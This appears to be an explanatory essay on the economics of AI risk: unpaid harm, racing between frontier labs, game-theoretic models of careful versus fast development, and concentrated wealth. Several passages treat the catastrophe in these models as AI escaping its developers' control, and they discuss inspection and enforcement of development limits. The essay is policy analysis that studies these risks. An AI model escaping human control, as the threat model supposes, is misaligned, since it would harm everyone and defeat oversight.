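# Market competition, unpriced harm and concentrated wealth as sources of AI risk

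## Unpriced harm, races and ownership: the economics in brief

Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). They compete for customers, researchers and investors, and some economists and AI researchers fear that a lab in a hurry will take risks that could harm other people. Many also fear that a few owners will collect most of the gains from AI, along with considerable political influence. The ideas behind both fears predate AI and come from the economics of pollution, patents, accidents and the division of income between workers and owners.

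### Harm that a company does not pay for

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a decision, and that the decider does not pay for or get paid for. Pollution is the textbook case. *Externalities*, Helbling's primer for the International Monetary Fund, describes a polluter who weighs the direct costs of production but ignores the neighbours' medical bills, and so produces too much. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives an example from AI, the software that courts use to predict who will reoffend. When the software is biased, it harms defendants, who did not buy it.

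Suppose that launching a new model early is worth 2 billion dollars to a company but adds a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident costing 5 trillion. The expected cost is the chance times the harm, or 5 billion dollars, which is more than the launch is worth. But if the whole company is worth 500 billion, its owners cannot lose more than that, whatever a court orders. Their own expected loss is 0.1 per cent of 500 billion, or half a billion, which is less than the 2 billion gain, so they launch.

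With the same figures, this happens when the added chance of an accident is between 0.04 and 0.4 per cent. The owners come out ahead at any risk below 0.4 per cent, but above 0.04 per cent the full expected harm exceeds the gain. The upper limit is ten times the lower one because the harm is ten times what the company is worth.

Lawyers call a company in this position judgement-proof, because the harm it causes exceeds its assets and insurance, so it cannot pay in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this distorts decisions. A person with 30,000 dollars treats a liability of 100,000 like one of 30,000. Similarly, an electric utility may build a nuclear plant that it should not build, and then spend too little on safety. Let x be the cost of the care taken, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as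 small as possible. An owner who cares only about expected money, and whose assets y are smaller than h, minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so spends too little on precautions.

That formula assumes strict liability, under which the injurer pays for any accident he causes. Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer who takes due care owes nothing. Because taking due care removes the whole liability, it can be worthwhile even for someone who could never pay in full. To apply this rule to a new technology, however, a court has to know what due care would have been.

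The 5 trillion dollar figure is invented but not absurd. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that no single firm could pay for the damage from a sufficiently large AI catastrophe, and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars to give a sense of scale. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, has made the same argument using the example of a cyberattack that does 5 trillion dollars of damage and a lab worth 800 billion. He concluded that companies have little incentive to prevent such an event.

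*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026), a blog post that quotes Ball, objects that "little" is too strong. Baker gives the accident a 1 in 10,000 chance and assumes that the company goes bankrupt once it owes $400 billion, because much of its market value is goodwill. The expected harm is then $500 million, of which the company counts $40 million. But the first precautions reduce risk the most, so in Baker's model the company would spend $13.3 million on safety, where the full harm would justify $35.2 million. The company therefore counts less than a twelfth of the expected harm but still spends more than a third of what it should. The remaining risk is still more than ten times what it should be. Baker chose the curve that links spending to risk, so only the general shape of the result is informative.

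Real companies could do better or worse than this calculation suggests. Askell and colleagues treat firms as pure profit-seekers but do not find the assumption plausible, since people who run labs also care about not hurting anyone. Companies could do worse because the owners lose their half billion in expectation only if someone can prove who caused the accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that incentives weaken when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Nobody knows the probability of an accident either, so a lab that honestly believes the risk is 0.01 per cent will launch, and it may be wrong about the risk.

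### Safety research that rivals can copy

Externalities can also be benefits, as with safety research. Once a lab publishes a method for making models safer, it cannot stop its rivals from using the method, and their use does not limit its own. Economists call anything with these two properties a public good, and markets supply too little of it.

Suppose a method costs 30 million dollars to develop and would save each of three labs 20 million in failures, or 60 million in total. A lab that pays for it alone loses 10 million, so each lab prefers to wait for another to develop it. If the three split the bill, each pays 10 million and saves 20 million. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends such joint research as one way out of a race. Even then, the labs would ignore the method's value to everyone else, including people not yet born, who cannot pay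 for it. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh, in remarks on the Australian Treasury (2026) website, lists externalities between generations and global public goods among the reasons institutions spend too little on preventing human extinction.

Not all safety work is a public good. A lab can keep a finding secret, and customers will pay for some kinds of safety, such as a model that reliably does what they ask. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, observes that a company's commercial strategy can raise or lower its customers' demand for safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI safety as a whole is a public good. The shortfall in safety work should be worst for work that protects outsiders and improves no product.

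### The standard remedies

Liability law makes a company pay after an accident, up to the limit of its assets and insurance. A tax of the kind the economist Arthur Pigou proposed for polluters in 1920 charges the company for the expected harm to others before any accident happens. Rules require every company to take certain precautions beforehand, and their quality depends on how well the regulator understands the technology. Companies can also agree among themselves to show restraint, if each can check that the others comply and if antitrust law, which prohibits agreements and conduct that restrict competition, permits the agreement.

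The people at risk could also pay the company to be careful. Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that such bargains can work, but as Helbling explains, they need clear property rights, low bargaining costs and parties who know the same facts. A landlord and the factory next door might meet these conditions, but the world's population and an AI lab will not.

### Two games

The company in the example would launch early even if it had no competitors, provided the launch was worth 2 billion. Competition makes matters worse because if a lab waits, a rival may launch instead, and the lab will have given up the money while removing little of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal model of such a race. It separates this contest for the prize from what it calls the hazard externality, the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

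The simplest version has two labs, A and B, each of which can be careful or fast. In each cell below, the first number is how well A does and the second is how well B does.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for being fast. A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither lab can gain by changing only its own, is for both to be fast.

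If each 4 becomes a 2, winning alone is worth less than shared restraint. If B is careful, A does best by being careful too, with 3 against 2. If B is fast, A still does best by being fast, with 1 against 0. There are now two equilibria, with both labs careful or both fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare alone. The outcome depends on whether each lab trusts the other to be careful. With these payoffs, A should be careful if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to be careful.

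In the prisoner's dilemma trust is useless, because a lab that was certain of its rival's restraint would still go fast. Someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty on speed a little larger than 1 would do it, since 4 minus the penalty is then less than 3, and 1 minus the penalty is less than 0. In the stag hunt no penalty is necessary. Inspections, open communication and a believable promise may be enough, and a government that imposed heavy fines would be solving a problem it could have solved with information. (Repeated play blurs the line, since a lab may hold back today for fear of retaliation tomorrow. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would leave little time for that.)

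As the number of labs grows, each lab finds it harder to trust that all the others will hold back. Suppose there are five labs, and a single fast one is enough to undermine the others' restraint. If the rivals' choices are independent, a lab must be about 84 per cent sure that each of its four rivals will hold back to have an even chance that they all will.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the numbers in the table: a high reward for joint restraint (the 3), a small loss for the lab that holds back alone (the 0), a small gain for the lab that races while the other holds back (the 4), and a bad result when everyone races (the 1).

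The literature disagrees about whether AI races are a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a stag hunt, because the danger to the winner is so great that a rational state would prefer mutual restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma as the central tenet of those who favour racing, and then disputes it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, assigns capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. None of these works measures what labs stand to gain. For an ordinary product launch, where the winner takes customers and outsiders carry most of the risk, the prisoner's dilemma seems the better guess. For a system that might kill its makers along with everyone else, the stag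 hunt is more plausible, but only if every maker believes it might. If A thinks the danger is exaggerated and still values going fast alone at 4, A goes fast whatever B does. B, who values going fast alone at 2, then does best to go fast too.

There may also be no significant race. Askell and colleagues concede that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. They also argue that drug companies, despite strong reasons to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of failure. Some coordination failures are even welcome, such as a price war that gives customers cheaper goods.

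This last point matters for agreements between labs, because the numbers in the table cover only what happens to the labs. A pact that moves both from 1 to 3 makes the labs better off and probably makes outsiders safer, but the labs can still settle on more risk than outsiders would accept. The two problems also interact. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that, in a two-firm model, firms would find it easier to hold back together if they took some of society's losses into account.

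### The benefit that innovators do not capture

The effects described so far lead to too much speed, but innovation also has a large externality in the opposite direction. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States captured only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices and better goods. A company that keeps so little of the value it creates will invest too little, and useful technology will arrive later than it should.

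Applying that figure to the early launch reverses the conclusion. If the company's 2 billion dollars is 2 per cent of the total gain, society gains 100 billion, far more than the expected accident cost of 5 billion. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of innovation of every kind, and the example concerns a single model released some months sooner. Much of the company's gain from being early may also be business taken from a rival that was about to offer nearly the same product. If 1.9 of the 2 billion came from that rival, only 0.1 billion would reflect anything new. At 2 per cent, that corresponds to a social gain of 5 billion, which equals the expected harm.

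The case against haste depends on how much of the gain from launching first is new value and how much is taken from other labs. It is strongest when several labs are about to launch similar products and an accident could do enormous harm. The market may well be too slow to deliver a medical tool with modest risks and no close substitute.

### Who gets the gains

Income is what a person or a country earns over a period, such as a year. Wealth is what someone owns at a given date, minus debts. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets as profit, interest or rent. If a country earns 100 in a year and 60 of that is pay, the labour share is 60 per cent and the capital share is 40 per cent.

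A falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer. If AI doubled national income from 100 to 200 and cut the labour share from 60 to 40 per cent, total pay would rise from 60 to 80, while owners' income would triple from 40 to 120. Nor would a falling labour share increase inequality if every household owned the same amount of capital. The fear that automation will concentrate wealth therefore depends on both a rising capital share and narrow ownership of capital.

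That fear and the claim that competition weakens safety could each be right without the other. Labs could race recklessly while price competition passed the gains to their customers, or a careful monopolist could avoid every accident and leave its shareholders owning much of the economy. A remedy for one problem may worsen the other, since a merger between rivals ends their race but concentrates ownership.

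The two can also make each other worse. The more the winner expects to own, the larger the 4 in the table, and the harder it is to hold back. Rich companies can lobby against the rules and taxes that would make them pay for harm. Ball told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of 50 trillion dollars. Races and unpaid harm can in turn concentrate wealth, because a race that takes vast sums of money shuts out everyone who cannot raise them, and harm that companies don't pay for is a transfer to their owners. In the launch example, the shareholders gain 1.5 billion dollars in expectation, while people outside the company bear 4.5 billion of the expected cost.

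One effect works against all this. A company worth 5 trillion dollars has that much to lose. If a court could make it pay, it would take the full cost of the accident into account, and on these figures it would wait.

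## Three labs in a race: a model with numbers

The two games above used invented payoffs and let each lab choose only between being careful and being fast. Gan's model lets each lab choose its speed and assigns a number to each pressure on that choice. In the model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, a limit on development that binds all three labs at once, they take 69 months and the probability is 6 per cent. Several of the inputs are guesses, so the model is more useful for finding out which guesses matter than for forecasting.

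### What each lab chooses

Gan calls the dangerous stretch the takeoff period. It begins with an AI that automates the engineering side of machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has a stock of compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The lab uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research, a share x for capability research, which produces stronger models, and the rest for serving customers. It chooses only x, which stays fixed for the whole period. A lab going at full speed sets x to 50 per cent.

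Quadrupling the research compute only doubles the pace of progress. But better AI models help with the research, so the same compute achieves ten times as much at the end of the period as at the start. Because of this and the growing stock of chips, a lab at full speed needs about 15 months for the first half of the distance and about 3 for the second. In the model, three quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months.

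Hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A catastrophe here means a loss of control over AI or a failure on that scale. Some of the hazard comes from using a powerful model, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the 5 per cent share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of about 1.39 gives a probability of 75 per cent.

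A lab that slows down therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H, so a V of 1 per cent means that H falls by 0.01. If safety research taught the labs nothing, V would be negative at every speed, rivals would not slow down, and a common rule would not slow them either. In this model, the case for pacing, which means going slower so that safety work can keep up, depends entirely on the assumption that labs learn more when they take more time.

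A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them, and each of the N labs contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard. If they survive, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize Π. A lab's chance of winning the prize, p, depends on when it finishes relative to its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest's sensitivity to timing. With κ at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of both its rivals then has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three finish together.

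Each lab maximises

U = e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where the average runs over the N labs, T is the month in which this lab finishes and r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction by which a payoff loses value for each month of waiting. The first factor is the chance that everyone survives, the second is the cost of waiting, and the bracket is what the lab can expect to own at the end.

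### When a lab stops slowing down

Because the factors are multiplied together, we can compare the percentage by which a month of delay raises one factor with the percentage by which it lowers another.

Under a common rule all the labs wait together. Cumulative hazard falls by V, and the delay costs r. Nobody's chance of the prize changes. Another month is worth having as long as V exceeds r, so the labs stop slowing down where

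V = r.

Now let each lab decide for itself, but give the prize away by lottery, so that speed wins nothing. A lab that waits alone lowers only its own part of the hazard, which is worth V/N, and still pays the full r. It stops where V/N = r, or

V = Nr.

If speed does help to win the prize, the lab that waits also loses ground to its rivals. A month's delay lowers its chance of winning by κp(1 − p). When the labs are level, p is 1/N and the loss is κ(N − 1)/N². To turn this into a percentage of the lab's expected stake, one multiplies by Π/(Π/N + B). That equals Nπ, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the labs could own together. The delay thus costs κ(N − 1)π/N on top of r. Setting V/N equal to the sum and multiplying by N gives

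V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

For three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The common rule then stops at a V of 0.25 per cent a month, and the labs in the lottery stop at 0.75 per cent. For racing labs, the contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent, to the lottery figure, for a total of 8.25 per cent. In the baseline, V rises with the labs' speed, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

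If all three racing labs waited one more month, the chance of survival would rise from 25 to about 27 per cent. If only one lab waited, it would get a third of that benefit, a 2.75 per cent cut in cumulative hazard. It would lose 0.25 per cent to discounting and 2.5 per cent to lower odds of winning the prize, so it would only break even.

| | Common rule | Separate labs, prize by lottery | Racing labs |
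|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle for a month of delay (per cent) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8.3 |
| Share of compute for capability research (per cent) | 0.06 | 0.33 | 50 |
| Takeoff period (months) | 69 | 55 | 18 |
| Probability of catastrophe (per cent) | 6 | 12 | 75 |

This common rule is the one the labs would choose to maximize their joint profit. They are therefore going far too fast even for their own interests, without counting the effects on outsiders.

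Research continues even when it gets only 0.06 per cent of a lab's compute. Compute doubles more than eleven times in 69 months, so by the end that share is larger than the lab's entire stock at the start. This works only if somebody keeps paying for chips at that rate while the labs release almost nothing new, which seems doubtful. If the rule is allowed to delay the finish by at most a year, the best the labs can do is finish in 30 months with a 47 per cent probability of catastrophe.

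### One careful lab, or more safety research

When only one lab adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. The rivals slow a little because each now has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, which makes a further head start worth slightly less. Their hurdle drops only from about 8.3 to about 7.5 per cent a month.

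Even this modest help depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's baseline, the prize is three times as large as the business each lab keeps anyway. With three labs, that happens to be exactly the size at which rivals ignore a small slowdown. If the prize were smaller, they would respond to one by speeding up.

More safety research helps, though the labs use up part of the gain. If every lab has to put 25 per cent of its compute into safety, racing labs raise their capability research to 75 per cent and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 per cent. The same safety share under a common rule gives 4.1 per cent. Better safety research has a similar fate. When a month of it yields a quarter more knowledge, the probability at the old speed would be 63 per cent, but the labs speed up and it ends at 66. (The White House Accord of September 2026 asks for safety controls and leaves speed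 alone, so in this model it can lower the risk without slowing the race.)

But a lab that devotes 75 per cent to capability and 25 per cent to safety has nothing left for customers, and a real lab would soon run out of money that way. This split is possible in the model because the payoff omits customer revenue, so the figure of 53.6 per cent probably overstates how far labs would go to offset a safety requirement.

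### Why publishing everything would end the race

The labs could reach the coordinated pace without a limit on speed if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All of them would then work from the same frontier. A lab that did more research would bring every lab's finishing date forward equally, so it could not get ahead and its chance of the prize would stay at 1/N.

Publication also changes how much of the hazard a lab takes into account. With separate frontiers, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but bears only 1/N of the hazard it adds. With a shared frontier, its contribution moves both the common finishing date and the common hazard by only 1/N as much. The two factors of 1/N cancel, so the lab weighs hazard against time exactly as the industry would. The stopping condition is again V = r, with an average research share of 0.06 per cent.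 A lottery for the prize would have left the labs at 0.33 per cent, because it removes the contest but still leaves each lab bearing only part of the hazard it adds.

Actual releases fall far short of complete publication. A company that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, which at a κ of 0.075 improves its odds against a rival by about 25 per cent. Labs also keep some research private, which restores the incentive to hurry on that part. A model that anyone can download may reveal little about how its maker trained it. Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors, who would also read the findings. It also leaves out the danger that criminals or hostile states would use what the labs publish, because the catastrophe it considers comes from AI that escapes its developers' control. Complete publication is therefore more useful as evidence about what drives the race than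 as a policy.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75 per cent probability and the 18 months are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has estimated the 50 per cent research share either. Gan assumed that racing labs choose it and then looked for the κ that would make them do so. Discounting and the unpaid hazard explain 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest because nothing else in the model could account for it. If real labs hurry because their leaders think the danger is small or their investors are impatient, this method would count that as competition for the prize.

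The contest's share of the gap also depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the common rule. If each lab is first made to count all the hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because each force multiplies the other's effect, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take more risk for the same prize.

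If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the average falls to 44 per cent. Racing labs then stop at 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the common rule's hurdle, compared with 33 times in the baseline. The common rule still lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 per cent, but the contest is no longer the larger part of the explanation.

The calibration fails below a probability of about 11.8 per cent, because labs would then go faster than the assumed speed even without a contest. At 10 per cent, for instance, the value of a month at the assumed research share is 0.63 per cent, less than the 0.75 per cent at which labs would stop even if the prize went by lottery. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent, although for a broader question than the model's. Anyone who accepts those figures should put more of the blame on unpaid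 harm and impatience. At 10 per cent, a common rule would still slow the labs, since 0.63 is more than 0.25.

The calibration also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Compressing the same total danger into fewer months makes each month more dangerous, so hurrying through avoids more danger. With a 9-month period, a lab whose rivals put 50 per cent of their compute into research would do better either by slowing almost to zero or by going as fast as it can, and no κ makes 50 per cent a stable choice. Labs can still race in a short takeoff. If κ stays at 0.075, they put 95 per cent of their compute into research and finish in 7 months. Median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, and the baseline is at the slow end of that range.

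The model leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone other than the labs, and the benefit to customers of having better AI sooner. Outsiders might therefore want a slower pace than the common rule, and some customers a faster one. The 69 months are optimal for the labs, and the model can't show whether the social optimum is shorter or longer. The labs also choose once and never react to what they see a rival do, unlike the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already shown in 2016 that a prize for arriving first can weaken safety. Gan adds a way to split the effect into parts, though the accuracy of their estimated sizes depends on the inputs.

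### Does a race with more firms become more dangerous?

In Gan's baseline, both the share of compute that labs put into research and the probability of catastrophe rise as the number of labs grows from two to four. With two labs, the share is 11 per cent and the probability is 53 per cent. With three, they are 50 and 75 per cent. With four or five, the share reaches its limit of 95 per cent and the probability is 81 per cent. Each added lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the danger that each of them counts as its own.

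Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the same conclusion with a different model. In it, firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Gan's model adds a fourth lab with its own chips, whereas their model divides a fixed total of resources among more firms. As the number of firms grows, a larger share of that total goes to speed. They also find a critical market size above which firms race for AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected payoff for them. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive.

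A made-up example shows how a firm can rationally join a race that every firm would prefer nobody ran. Suppose that winning without doom is worth 10 to a firm, that doom is worth −20 to every firm, and that AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing doom, whoever builds it. Even for the winner, the expected value of AGI is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. But if four rivals are going ahead, a fifth firm can expect −8 if it stays out and −6.8 if it joins with a one in five chance of winning. Joining is therefore the better choice unless it raises the probability of doom above about 45 per cent.

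Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, the same thing: a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win. That would explain why executives warn about AI while building it, and why they ask for rules that would bind them as well as their competitors. A firm that believes its rivals will cause the catastrophe anyway has little to gain from its own caution, however terrible the catastrophe would be. This weakens the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* that a great enough danger to the winner will bring restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite case with a different kind of model, in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss.

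Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about restraint by one firm. They expect rivals to slow down if a firm can credibly commit to safety, whereas Gan finds that rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the prize. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on chips could therefore do harm when there are few firms.

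Polborn, one of the three, had earlier found the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which concluded that two rivals are the worst case and that each further rival makes the race less reckless. In that model, the firm with the loosest restrictions determines the danger for everyone. The gain from getting slightly ahead of N − 1 evenly matched rivals is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two firms, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. With more rivals, a firm therefore gains less by loosening its restrictions, while a catastrophe would harm it nearly as much. Two firms are the worst case as long as each would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning.

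The disagreement comes from how the models combine the labs' risks. In Gan's baseline, each of N labs is responsible for one Nth of the hazard, so a lab cares less about its own share as N grows. In Polborn's model, a firm that goes further than the others causes the whole increase in hazard by itself. Gan also tried a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. Competitive pressure still peaks at three labs in that version, but total risk keeps rising up to five labs because more labs can fail. Adding the labs' risks is about right if their systems fail independently, but if they all share a flaw that appears at some level of capability, the most reckless lab matters most. Nobody knows which of these describes AI, and the case for having fewer labs depends on the answer.

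### When two firms release too early, or too late

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) ask when a firm should release a finished product. Their model has two firms and two periods. Each firm can either spend the first period testing its product or release it at once, in which case everyone finds out whether it is safe. If a firm releases first and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other firm arrives.

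The figures below are invented, but the formulas come from Choi and colleagues. In each period, the whole market is worth a profit of 1 if the products are safe. There is a 20 per cent chance that they are unsafe, in which case liability is 4.5. An untested release therefore loses 0.1 on average in the first period. Testing always reveals the danger. The two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and the second period counts as much as the first.

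| Market share the first firm keeps | Both wait | Both release early | Early alone | Late alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 60 per cent | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 55 per cent | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Both firms always do better if both wait than if both release early. At 70 per cent, each prefers to release early whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma. At 60 per cent, each prefers to do what it expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt. If both release early in this case, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by the fear of missing out. At 55 per cent there is no race. The disagreement over which game the labs are playing is therefore partly about how much of the market a latecomer can win back, which could be measured.

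Competition can also make firms too slow, which Gan's model does not allow for. When tests are poor and the products are similar, each firm would like the other to release first so that it can learn from the result, and neither may release a product that both would be better off trying. This result assumes that a firm can stop the damage from an unsafe product by withdrawing it, which is true of a chatbot that gives bad advice but not of an AI that has escaped its makers' control.

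A firm with no rivals may still release a product too early. Let D be the harm to society from an unsafe product, L the part the firm has to pay, and C the consumers' benefit for each dollar of profit. The firm's timing is right when L = D/(1 + C), because its share of the harm then equals its share of the benefit. A firm that keeps a fifth of the benefit, for example, should pay for a fifth of the harm. If L is lower, the firm releases too early. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create. At that share, the right liability for the 5 trillion dollar accident would be 100 billion dollars, which the 500 billion dollar company in the earlier example could pay. The right liability is higher if part of the launch profit is merely taken from a rival.

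### Fewer firms and more power

With only one lab, Gan's racing condition reduces to V = r, the same as the common rule. A monopolist would take 69 months and run a 6 per cent risk, because it has nobody to overtake and bears all of the shared hazard. Merging two of the three labs would lower the risk from 75 to 53 per cent, less than a third of the reduction from merging all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments, along with a cautious public project that competes with the private firms.

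These calculations leave out how the owner of the only frontier lab could use it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites the fear that a company with a decisive lead would turn its economic dominance into political control. Dependence on one supplier also creates a more ordinary danger, since a flaw in a model used by banks, hospitals and government offices could disrupt all of them at once, as Choi and colleagues point out. Forethought's *Our research*, a summary of the group's work, recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also argues that rivalry gives firms a reason to prevent many everyday accidents. A merger would weaken that incentive.

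A common rule would give three separately owned labs the same low risk as a monopolist, so on these numbers it is a better choice than a merger if it can be enforced. But a lab that keeps to the coordinated pace gives up another month of speed for a 0.25 per cent reduction in hazard, when it would need a reduction of 8.3 per cent to make the delay worthwhile for itself. Each lab would gain a great deal by cheating in secret, so the rule requires inspectors who can see how a lab uses its chips. It also requires competition law that permits limits on research speed while still forbidding price agreements. A merger requires no inspectors, but it is hard to undo once the merged company has become powerful.

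## Can rivals hold back on their own? A two-firm model and two experiments

In Gan's model, each lab picks a speed once and never responds to what the others do. Real labs watch each other's releases and can change their plans every month, so if one lab slows down, its rival may slow down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out when that prospect is enough to stop a race. It appeared in September 2026, the same month Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to pace itself. In the model, two selfish firms can hold back without government intervention, but only if the danger to their own profits is large enough. Unless that danger is very large, each firm must also expect the other to hold back and be able to see quickly what the other is building.

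### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot affect.

There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, and it never falls as that distance grows. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the existing system stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

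A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Both firms therefore earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, so fear of disaster is the only reason to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it draws level. The leader may continue for a while, but then it stops until either safety or its rival catches up. Once level, the firms race if they are below the threshold and follow it at speed g once they reach it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

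### Three levels of hazard

As an invented example, suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. Safety moves at half of full speed, and the yearly hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

When two firms race instead of pacing, each makes an extra half-year of progress per year. That adds half of (20 − 10), or 5 per cent a year, to the growth of its profits. If the hazard is below 5 per cent a year, racing is worth the risk to both firms, and there is no equilibrium in which they pace forever. They have no coordination problem in this case, because both prefer to race. Only the people outside the firms whom a disaster would hurt have reason to object.

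When the hazard is above 5 per cent, both firms would be better off if both paced. With a hazard of 7 per cent and a discount rate of 15 per cent, pacing forever is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit and racing forever is worth 8.3 times. But if its rival will race regardless, the rival's progress hurts the firm either way, so by slowing down it gives up only 10 per cent a year, half of the full 20 per cent. It therefore races too as long as the hazard is below 10 per cent. So between 5 and 10 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt.

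Above 10 per cent, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a small lead would gain by staying on the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows down, because the short safe period is worth more than the lead the firm loses. In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

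Their example of the middle range shows that a firm may lose little by trying to pace. A leader on the threshold slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival is still racing, and starts racing again. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. If the rival had joined in the pacing, the leader would have earned about 0.370 on the same inputs, 7 per cent more than by racing from the start. A leader that thought its rival at least 17 per cent likely to join in would do better to try.

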